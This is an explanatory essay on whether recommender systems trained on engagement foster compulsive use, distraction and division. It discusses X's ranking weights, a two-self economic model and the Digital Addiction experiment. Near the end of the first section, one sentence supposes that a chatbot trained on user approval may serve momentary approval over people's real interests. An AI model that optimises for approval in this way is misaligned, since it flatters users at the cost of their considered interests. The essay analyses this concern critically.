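# Whether machine learning optimised for momentary preferences addicts, distracts or divides its users, and whether alignment can redirect it

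## The argument and its origins

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user from a large pool. The Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix are familiar examples. Social media attracts most of the criticism, though *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) treats it as one application among many. News aggregators, music services and online shops also use recommender systems.

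Ranking software needs a score to maximise. The usual one is engagement, which is measured behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Engagement data costs a company almost nothing to collect because users generate it by using the product, whereas few will make the effort to give ratings or answer surveys. Treating the data as a guide to taste assumes that what people choose shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference.

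Suppose someone opens a video app at eleven at night to find out how to fix a dripping tap. The answer takes four minutes, but more clips play automatically, and the person keeps watching until half past twelve. The next morning they are annoyed about it. The company has logged the ninety minutes of watching but not the annoyance. The person watched each extra clip because of a momentary preference, meaning what a person is drawn to do or approve of at the instant of choice. A reflective preference is what the person would endorse wanting after considering their aims, including aspirations they do not yet live up to. Here, it was probably to watch for four minutes and then sleep.

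Reflective preferences also differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. People answer surveys carelessly or give the answer that flatters them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short policy paper on feed design, says that feeds should aim to serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations" and that engagement alone doesn't show that they do.

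### Five premises and three harms

Critics of engagement-trained feeds differ in tone and emphasis, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Companies train recommender systems on momentary behaviour.
2. Momentary behaviour departs from what people want on reflection.
3. Strong optimisation for that behaviour widens the gap.
4. The results include compulsive use, distraction and division.
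5. A different training target, closer to what people want on reflection, would avoid those results.

Few people dispute that companies train their algorithms on users' behaviour, though large companies have long mixed in other signals, such as classifiers that spot clickbait. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe how builders train an algorithm to predict clicks and hope that it has identified preferences. They find the same flaw in software that automates a radiologist's work, which predicts the diagnosis a doctor gives in the moment, although the hospital needs the doctor's reflective judgment.

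The second premise requires behaviour to err in a consistent direction, because random errors would largely cancel out over millions of clicks. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect consistent error. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so training for accurate prediction favours them. The error then grows through a feedback loop, in which the ranking shapes what people see and therefore what they do, and their behaviour becomes the next round of training data. Lerman draws on existing experiments and does not run a new one, so the paper explains how the error could grow but does not measure its size.

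The argument does not assume that companies mean harm. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) suggest that the problem goes beyond any one company's incentives, and model users as having inconsistent preferences. If they are right, even a company that sincerely wanted happy users could misinterpret their behaviour.

The fourth premise combines three harms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Compulsive use means continuing when one would rather stop. It concerns a person's own time, so their own account is reasonable evidence of it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accordingly treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as a sign that a design is failing its users. Distraction is a loss of attention for other things, such as work or conversation. It is harder to attribute to ranking, because email and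 messaging, which involve no recommender, also interrupt people.

Division means hostility between groups. Researchers often measure it as affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Division fits the argument less well than addiction and distraction do. A committed partisan may spend an hour reading about the wickedness of the other party and still be glad of it after any amount of reflection. This reader's momentary and reflective preferences agree, but the hostility grows anyway. Because a feed that served reflective preferences perfectly could leave division unchanged or deepen it, the claim that a new training target would reduce division needs its own defence.

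Lerman instead traces polarization and poor adolescent mental health to a single structural origin, hoping that one account will do better than a separate remedy for each. She also notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems. A common cause is an attractive hypothesis, but researchers would have to establish it for each harm separately.

### From a conference paper to a public campaign

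An early academic statement of the argument came from within the field that builds these systems. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) told a conference of recommender researchers that behaviorism had become their dominant paradigm. They meant that researchers preferred logged behaviour to ratings and A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions of a product) to surveys, and ignored what users said whenever it conflicted with what they did. Their most telling example came from Neil Hunt of Netflix, who had pointed out two years earlier that the company's key metric, people watching films, cannot distinguish a user who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

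Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possible explanations when a person says one thing and does another. The person may misunderstand their own desires, in which case the company should treat the behaviour as the better guide. Or the person may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations built on past behaviour will entrench it. Behaviour logs look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other information, and Ekstrand and Willemsen proposed asking users. They conceded that behavioural signals work better than explicit ones in most current applications, and they offered no evidence of widespread harm. They wanted the field to find out whether recommenders feed people's "better or lesser selves".

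In 2013 Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, circulated an internal presentation calling on the company to minimise distraction and respect users' attention. It spread widely and started a movement called Time Well Spent, which the Center for Humane Technology credits with prompting product changes at Facebook, Apple and Google. Harris founded that nonprofit in 2018 with the technologists Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. A year later he made the broader charge that the technology industry was "downgrading humanity" to about 300 people in San Francisco. The audience included people from Apple, Google and Twitter, according to Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019).

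The campaign made the argument famous but also less precise. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* lists red notification badges, algorithmic curation, intermittent rewards and infinite scroll as addictive features, and it attributes polarization, loneliness and mental health crises to addictive design. Of these features, only algorithmic curation concerns what a recommender learns from. A company could retrain its ranking system and keep the badges and infinite scroll. Even good evidence that social media as a whole does harm therefore doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the training target.

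### Vendrov and Nixon's case

In 2019 the argument reached people who worry about advanced AI. Vendrov and Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. They framed the problem as one of alignment, which means making a system pursue what the people it serves want or value rather than a proxy for it. They wrote that popular recommenders optimise for metrics only weakly correlated with what users care about.

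Vendrov and Nixon proposed that systems should target the user's extrapolated volition, meaning what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Their examples were modest. A user might tell the system in plain language about a goal, such as getting fit, and the system would adjust its suggestions slightly to support it. Or once a month the user would see how they had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, set the division they would have preferred, and let the system steer towards it. Vendrov and Nixon also wanted alignment to take less work from users, since almost nobody uses the customisation settings that already exist.

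Vendrov and Nixon then estimated how much was lost by leaving the systems as they were, in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Facebook users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube reported more than a billion a day in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. They used a working total of 2.4 billion hours a day, which is 100 million days of use every day, or 100 million years of use every year. They guessed that an aligned system would make this time 1% better, a gain of a million QALYs a year.

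The hours are roughly right for the period. The three figures add up to a little over 2.1 billion, and recommendations played no part in some of that time, but corrections of that size hardly matter to an estimate this rough. The result depends on the 1%, which Vendrov and Nixon called conservative and did not derive from any measurement. They said the true loss could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. At the top of that range it would be 100 million QALYs, as much as the full value of every hour spent on the services. A figure that high makes sense only if the damage extends to the rest of people's lives. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers in their wider ranking of causes meant anything.

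The larger part of Vendrov and Nixon's case concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can. They argued that recommenders and AGI share technical problems: resisting hostile manipulation, learning values from ordinary language, making good use of scarce human feedback, and explaining decisions to people. Because recommenders already have billions of users, researchers can quickly test whether an idea works. On this basis they guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem, and they scored this indirect benefit above the direct one. They also warned that early success would create false confidence if people came to trust well-behaved feeds and the methods behind them then failed on more capable systems.

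### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reviewed the evidence of harm in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay. They had called recommender software extremely addictive and linked it to damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, citing four sources. Two were news articles, which Shah set aside as unreliable. Another was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, in which he could find no connection to harmed relationships. The last did report that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why recommenders should be blamed when the cause could as easily be email. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem.

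One of the essay's authors agreed, conceding in a note added on 18 October 2021 that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", but adding that the main argument did not strongly depend on it. The second point holds up better than one might expect, because the million QALYs are a missed benefit. They come from a supposed improvement in the hours people spend on the services, and would stand even if nobody were addicted or radicalised. But the concession does not support the 1% figure, and it removes most of the urgency from the essay's opening.

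The two sides still disagreed about whether the remedy requires a proven harm. The author who replied thought that optimising for people's considered, retrospective judgement would do good in most circumstances, even without a specific problem to fix. Shah answered that without one, nobody can be sure that changing such a large system will help rather than hurt. For example, a model trained on too few judgements might rate something terrible highly. People might rate all their "unvirtuous fun" poorly and then abandon a product that no longer contained any. If they could direct their feed in plain language, they might ask it for proof that their opponents are awful. Shah also thought that anyone who cared mainly about AGI should work on it directly.

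An engineer on Netflix's recommender raised a more practical difficulty in the same thread. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. The engineer asked what it would reveal about their true preference if Netflix served the documentaries and more people cancelled. The engineer did not know how to measure whether a recommender was aligned, and so could not tell whether anyone was making progress. The complaint is fair, because a recommender cannot be trained toward a target that nobody can measure.

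### A research agenda

Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues (2021) turned the proposal into a programme of research in *What are you optimizing for?*. They defined the recommender alignment problem as fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society. This definition is broader than serving each user's reflective preferences, and under it division can count as a problem even when every user is content.

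Stray and colleagues began with what companies already did, which they called values engineering. Staff notice a problem such as clickbait, people label examples of it, and engineers train a classifier on the labels and use its output to adjust the ranking. They found that this had worked for a variety of issues, but objected that it is slow and reactive and favours the problems designers and their friends happen to notice. Fixing one problem can also cause another. For example, a company that switches from clicks to time spent may get less clickbait and more addiction. They acknowledged that Facebook had rebuilt several of its systems around "meaningful social interactions" in 2017 and 2018, as a stand-in for well-being, but had published nothing on whether anyone's well-being improved.

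For the future, they proposed better measures of alignment, a role for users and other affected people in design, and interfaces that let a system keep learning a person's values as the person uses it. Their last proposal, which is closest to the original argument, was to show people a summary of the past month's recommendations, give them time to think, and train the system on their judgments.

The same hope persists in Forethought's research note *Design Sketches* (2026), which imagines feeds people would still be glad to have seen weeks later. Forethought judges that a basic version could already be built, but warns that people may struggle to say, even in hindsight, which content was worth their time. The argument now extends beyond feeds. The Center for Humane Technology names AI, including manipulative chatbots, as its current challenge, and a chatbot trained on whether users approve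 of its answers is open to the same suspicion as a feed trained on clicks.

Only the first of the five premises is largely documented, and its open questions concern how the training works in practice. The other four need testing. Critics have to show that engagement departs in a consistent direction from what people want on reflection, and that optimisation widens the gap, possibly by changing people's preferences. They also have to show compulsive use, distraction and division separately, and trace each to the ranking rather than to phones or wider social change. The remedy needs a workable account of what people want on reflection, a way to learn it, results from real users, and companies willing to adopt the remedy.

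## How ranking by engagement mistakes impulse for preference

Each time someone opens a social app, software assembles a feed by gathering candidate posts, predicting what the user would do with each one, combining the predictions into a score and sorting the posts by score. It then logs what the user did, and engineers train the next version on the logs. Behaviour stands in for preference both when the software scores a post and later when the company decides which changes to the software to keep.

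### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show these steps in a working product. According to the notes that X (2026) released with the code, candidates for its "For You" feed come from two sources. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches posts from everyone else. It condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts that match best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code after an August 2026 update, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 get through scoring and 35 reach the screen.

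A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of about sixty ways, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. X adapted the network from its chatbot, Grok, and reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. The network therefore learns what is relevant to a person from records of what people did before.

Sorting requires a single number for each post, so the software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

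score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. It has two posts to rank for the same user, a quarrel about parking and a tutorial on mending a tap.

| Action | Weight | Probability for the quarrel | Probability for the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Share | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
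| **Score** | | **1.45** | **0.72** |

The quarrel ranks first with twice the tutorial's score, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the tutorial. Comments account for 1.00 of the quarrel's 1.45 points, and a furious comment counts as much as a grateful one. Lowering the weight on comments wouldn't easily change the order, because the tutorial would rank first only if a comment were worth less than 0.875, which is less than a like.

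The user sees the quarrel and replies to it, and the system logs the reply. If the tutorial was too far down for the user to reach, the log contains nothing about it. Engineers then retrain the network on this data, which completes the feedback loop that Lerman describes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the data matters more than the algorithm that learns from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, he argued that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

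Engineers also change the system by hand and use A/B tests to choose which changes to keep. Suppose someone proposes raising the comment weight from 10 to 12. The company gives the new version to a random sample of users, and if they comment more and return more often than everyone else, it gives the new version to everybody. Twitter's engineers reasoned similarly on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow (2019). When they ranked the most relevant tweets first, people had more conversations and were more likely to come back, and the engineers attributed this to people finding Twitter more useful and more fun. They had measured the conversations and visits but inferred the reason, with support from user surveys.

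### The weights X has published

Twitter first released its weights in 2023, which Narayanan called the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The company had to publish them separately from the code because staff adjust them too often to keep them in it. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the first version a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75. The company soon revised the list, and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, by Landian News, gave the new reply weight as 13.5, with a like at 0.5 and a retweet at 1.

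In August 2026 X published the weights it was using in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), listed them for a Russian security news site. These are some of them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
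| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight in X's ranking code multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will act on a post, for example by liking or reporting it, not the number of people who have already done so. Users quickly misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and a day later X's developers added a comment to the code explaining the mistake. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have much effect on the score. Even though the report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight, the report term in a typical score is less than half the size of the like term.

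With these weights, and with a share counted as a copied link, the invented quarrel scores 0.925 and the tutorial 0.56, so the quarrel still ranks first. But if the network also predicts a 1% chance that the user will press "not interested" on the quarrel, its score falls by 0.432, putting it below the tutorial. Critics who describe feeds as maximising clicks leave out this negative feedback. Narayanan welcomed its heavy weight in 2023 because it let people improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want.

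X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third post keeps about 44%. It also found that posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score and that a final step spaces out similar posts. Another adjustment favours conversation between people who follow each other by raising the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20.

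X keeps changing these weights. By early December the weight on "not interested" had reached −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release. The weight on likes had risen faster, to 0.708, so the penalty was worth about 79 likes, down from 86 in August. X had also begun labelling posts that solicit replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their ranking. Mick could not confirm that this was in force, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

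Stray and colleagues called this kind of patching values engineering. It partly answers the complaint about quarrels, but the score still doesn't measure reflective preference, because every action in the table is something a person does on seeing a post. Someone who resents the lost hour the next morning has usually pressed none of the negative buttons, and may have liked several of the posts.

Time spent looking is the least deliberate signal. Narayanan approved of Twitter's leaving it out of the 2023 formula, because a feed that optimises for it will promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 formula includes it, at 0.004 points a second. A minute of expected viewing therefore adds 0.24 points, about as much as a 48% chance of a like. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against reading such sums as real exchange rates between different behaviours.

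### The two-self model

Ranking by engagement can do more harm the further people's behaviour departs from what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will put the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be safe.

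Their model divides the user into two selves. The reflective self wants a certain amount of content and compares the feed with other ways to spend the time. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and reacts faster. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. When it doesn't, the reflective self gets to choose. Four quantities describe the situation:

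- Value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants another.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self continue regardless of the reflective self.

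At the start of a visit, the reflective self wants to stay. It is certain to want the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − q) items. Each item is worth v but uses time worth W, so this phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q). The impulsive self makes no difference yet, because both selves want to stay.

Then the reflective self has had enough. The user leaves at once unless the last item caught the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. The next item may do the same, so the expected overrun is p + p² + p³ and so on, or p/(1 − p) items. None of them is worth anything to the reflective self, and each still uses time worth W. The overrun therefore costs pW/(1 − p). Putting the two phases together gives:

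expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is below zero, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and would gain 5 from them. Now let the company make its content steadily more moreish and change nothing else:

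| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

Sessions are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them. As long as the user still gains something from visiting, the company can make the content slightly more moreish, and the user will still come and stay longer. A company that maximises session length will keep doing this until the gain is used up. If it goes any further, the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company can't foresee this from session length, which climbs from 5 to 10 and then drops to zero.

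The company in the model wants its users to be happy, but it can see only how long a session lasts, not how much it benefits the user. Suppose its engineers find a change that lengthens the average session from five items to nine. The change might have raised moreishness to 0.8, which cuts the user's utility from 5 to 1. Or it might have left moreishness at zero and raised the span to 8/9 with content that holds people's interest for longer, which raises utility to 9. An A/B test on session length would give the same result in both cases. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem if the plug-in could learn only from the user's activity.

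Users who leave can reveal the difference. The single user in the example quits without warning, but real users have different alternatives for their time, so some leave sooner than others. If a second user has an outside option worth 1.5, both people visit at a moreishness of 0.5, and each sees six items. At 0.8 the second user gives up the app, while the first stays for nine items. The average session among remaining users has risen by half, but total consumption has fallen from twelve items to nine. A company that counts who has stopped coming, as well as how long the rest stay, has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

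### When longer sessions are good news

Moreish content is often better content. A well-told story holds the impulsive self and also pleases the reflective one, so Kleinberg and colleagues let value rise with moreishness. If the average item in the example above is worth 2 + p, utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as moreishness goes from zero to 0.55, and sessions lengthen from 5 items to a little over 6. Over that range, a company that chases engagement benefits its users. Beyond it, sessions keep growing but utility falls, reaching zero at a moreishness of about 0.9, when sessions run to more than fourteen items. Because the company sees sessions lengthen throughout, it can't observe when its policy stops helping users and starts harming them.

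Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a short repair video is worth 3 per item and has a span of 0.5, so a user watches two items for a net gain of 4. A padded series is worth 1.3 per item and has a span of 0.9. The user takes longer to get what they came for, so the session is five times as long, at ten items, but the net gain is only 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user in only two ways: it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value. A regulator or designer who looked only for compulsion would miss padded content.

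They also show that maximising engagement harms the user little if no content is very moreish and all of it is of similar value. For instance, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and values stay within 0.05 of 2, a user whose ideal session is five items loses at most about 0.6, out of a possible 5 or so. But if moreishness can reach 0.8, the same formula allows a loss of more than 8, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't show which case describes a real feed.

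In the same model, autoplay raises moreishness because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to step in. A reminder to take a break is like an item with no moreishness and no value, and almost nobody feels satisfied after seeing one, so its span is close to 1. Replacing one item in ten with a reminder in the feed with p = 0.8 shortens sessions from 9 items to about 8 and nearly doubles utility, from 1 to 1.9. The same change in a feed with p = 0.1 lowers utility from 4.9 to 4.3, because the reminders interrupt people who had little trouble stopping. In its list of addictive features, the Center for Humane Technology treats features similar to autoplay, such as infinite scroll, as harmful in themselves, whereas in this model the harm depends on what the feed contains.

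The number of choices on the screen matters for a related reason. A page with more thumbnails is more likely to include something the reflective self values, but also more likely to include something the impulsive self can't resist. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. In most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, maximising engagement led to more options than were best for the user, though they also found a case where it led to fewer.

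### How much depends on the assumptions

The model treats every item as an independent draw from the same supply. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that posts at the top of a ranking may differ from those lower down, but they argue that sessions are short compared with the stock of suitable content, so the mix hardly changes. Their argument covers a feed running out of good posts, but not one that adapts as people use it. X's retrieval draws on a user's recent interactions as well as a lasting profile, so someone who replies to one quarrel may soon see others. If so, moreishness rises during the session, and the overrun will be longer than one calculated from the first few items.

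A related simplification is that the reflective self loses interest all at once. In an alternative version, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The user then reaches a point after which they would leave given the chance, and the behaviour is much the same. Past use doesn't change the user in either version, so Kleinberg and colleagues write of moreishness rather than addiction, in which consumption usually alters later wants. They say habit is probably part of overuse too, but their model leaves it out.

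The cold turkey result assumes that users foresee their impulsive behaviour well enough to judge correctly whether visits are worthwhile overall, even if they don't know p or q. Suppose moreishness is 0.9, but a user believes it is 0.5 and expects to gain 4 from each visit. They stay for fourteen items and end up 4 worse off than if they had done something else, and they keep coming back as long as the false belief lasts. So gaining nothing is the worst outcome only for people who know themselves well. People who follow a link from a friend's message may not have decided to visit at all, so quitting may not protect them either.

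In another respect, the result is too gloomy, because the cold turkey example assumes that a company can raise moreishness as far as it likes without changing anything else, and that it cares only about session length. Real companies also track whether people return, so they have reason to stop well short of the point at which everyone is about to leave, even if they never learn what a session was worth.

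Lastly, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so anything the impulsive self enjoys adds nothing to welfare. At a moreishness of 0.8, the four unwanted items reduce the user's welfare by 4. If each item gave the user some idle pleasure worth 1, and that pleasure counted, the user would be as well off as with no moreishness. Many people would say that an evening of silly videos was worth something even though they had meant to go to bed. Whether a system should favour the reflective self's preferences is a separate dispute.

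Even with these assumptions loosened, session length alone cannot distinguish delighted users from users who can't stop, which was Neil Hunt's worry about Netflix's key metric. Estimating how many users can't stop requires measuring overuse.

### Why the data favour fast reactions

Kleinberg and colleagues explain what follows if a company's content becomes more moreish, but not why training would push it that way. Lerman sees a bias in the data towards fast reactions, which outnumber considered ones and are easier to predict. This bias would help to explain the push. She calls the resulting mismatch between what algorithms optimise and what people want "functional misalignment".

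If someone scrolls past 200 posts in half an hour, reacts quickly to forty and thinks hard about two, the log holds twenty quick reactions for every considered one. A network trained to reduce its total error can therefore reduce it far more by predicting the quick reactions correctly. Lerman adds that people fall back on mental shortcuts when they have too much to take in, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. A crowded feed would then produce more of the reactions that are easiest for the network to learn.

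This doesn't show that feeds promote whatever triggers fast reactions. A post's score depends on the probability of each action multiplied by its weight, so being easy to predict doesn't raise the score. If a network predicts with near certainty that a user will ignore a post, the post ranks near the bottom. X gives its larger weights to rarer actions. Copying a link counts forty times as much as a like, which partly offsets the large number of likes in the data.

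The correction is limited, though, because the company can weight only the actions it records. Rare actions aren't always thoughtful, either. A reply takes more effort than a like, but people write plenty of replies in anger, and in the two-post example the heavy weight on comments put the quarrel first. Lerman's argument is therefore more convincing about the data than about the finished ranking.

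Her clearest evidence for the feedback loop comes from MusicLab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead became more visible and so gained more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones did so varied widely between groups that had started out identical. A song's quality, measured in a control group, was a poor guide to its success. The experiment shows that a ranking can create part of the popularity it appears to measure. But the list was not personalised, no network learned from it, and the researchers did not compare people's impulses with their considered judgement. The experiment therefore supports the feedback loop but not the claim about fast reactions.

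If Lerman is right, some popular remedies will fail. Better prediction won't help, because a system could forecast engagement perfectly and still optimise for the wrong thing. Lerman also argues that openness isn't enough, because people who understand how a feed influences them will still react to it. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X told users it was publishing its code so that they could see "why they see particular content". Publishing the code did at least let outsiders check the weights and correct the story about the 468 likes.

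She also argues that collecting more behavioural data cannot close the gap, since it only adds to the same biased record. This is true of clicks and minutes, but Kleinberg and colleagues are more hopeful about other kinds of behaviour. If many people leave as soon as a break reminder appears, or if more people switch such reminders on while engagement is rising, a company has some evidence that its content is keeping people longer than they want to stay.

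## Whether engagement ranking causes compulsive use and distraction

Researchers cannot tell from engagement logs how many people stay on an app longer than they want to, so they have measured it by paying people to use their phones less, letting them set their own limits, closing their accounts and cutting off their phones' internet access. These experiments change a whole product, and often several at once. Fewer experiments change only the ranking, and the case against engagement ranking depends mostly on those.

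### Four meanings of addiction

People might use the word "addicted" for four different kinds of app use. Suppose four people each spend three hours a day on the same video app. A pensioner who enjoys it and wouldn't change anything is only a heavy user. A student who opens it at every bus stop without thinking, and doesn't mind, has a habit. A nurse who means to stop at ten every evening but stops at midnight has a self-control problem. A cook who has lost a job over it, becomes distressed without it and has tried several times to give it up may have a clinical disorder.

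Use is compulsive when a person keeps going but would rather stop. Economists use a similar standard for addiction, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define in *Digital Addiction* as self-control problems combined with habit formation. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. The two reinforce each other, because if a nurse spends hours on an app tonight without intending to, the app will be harder to resist tomorrow.

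Clinicians expect more evidence of addiction, such as withdrawal symptoms and damage to the rest of a person's life. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but not social media addiction (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction*, policy brief, 2026). The World Health Organization's manual lists gaming disorder as a medical condition but also omits social media addiction, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*. Even so, in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the first social media addiction case to reach trial.

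### The Digital Addiction experiment

Allcott and colleagues made the main economic measurement between March and July 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. An app on each person's Android phone recorded what was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day.

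To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps. They announced the offer three weeks before it began, and it lasted three weeks.

| Three-week period | Payment | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Announced, not yet in force | 5 minutes |
| During | $2.50 an hour | 56 minutes |
| First period after | None | 19 minutes |
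| Second period after | None | 12 minutes |

People who cared only about the money would have gone straight back to their old use when it stopped. The reduction that outlasted the payments is therefore the evidence of habit. Allcott and colleagues treat past use as a stock that fades with time and makes current use more attractive. A fraction ρ of the stock carries over from one period to the next, and each minute in the stock adds λ minutes to current use. The last three rows of the table then give two equations:

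19 = λρ × 56

12 = λ(ρ × 19 + ρ² × 56)

With unrounded data, ρ comes to about 0.30 and λ to about 1.15, so cutting use by a minute a day for three weeks lowers use by about a third of a minute a day over the next three weeks. The experiment doesn't show why. People might have lost an automatic urge to open the app or fallen out of touch with friends who use it.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance, away from the temptation. They were not paid to use the tool, but 89% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Among those given the tool, use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The average participant was also willing to give up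 $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though someone without a self-control problem would have no reason to pay for a restriction on themselves.

The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from combining the two treatments. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day, which Allcott and colleagues take to be the direct effect of temptation. Over a longer period, lower use would also weaken the habit, which would lower use further until it settled at a new level:

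long-run reduction = 24.3 / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of 153 minutes. Half of it is an extrapolation, and one result counts against the extrapolation. If lower use had been weakening the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. However, four in five people with the tool could postpone a limit when they reached it, so the limits probably left some temptation in place. The 31% is a reasonable guess about the eventual effect, but the measured 16% is safer to rely on.

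Unwanted use also varies widely around this average. Allcott and colleagues estimate it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People who overuse the apps may still be better off with them than without them. The 2026 brief estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, but cites estimates that a single platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

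The experiment also tests the two-self model's assumption that users foresee their impulses well enough to quit an app that leaves them worse off. Participants who had neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, though Allcott and colleagues calculate that they still failed to foresee about a quarter of the temptation. Most people seem to know roughly how much they will use these apps but still use them too much.

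This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm. The six apps also had notifications, endless scroll and messages from friends, and the browsers gave access to the rest of the web. Games, messaging and social media were among the kinds of app participants most wanted to use less, whereas they were content with their use of email and maps. Messaging apps and most games don't rank posts from strangers, so people can want to cut back on a product for reasons unrelated to a recommender.

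### Habit or addiction

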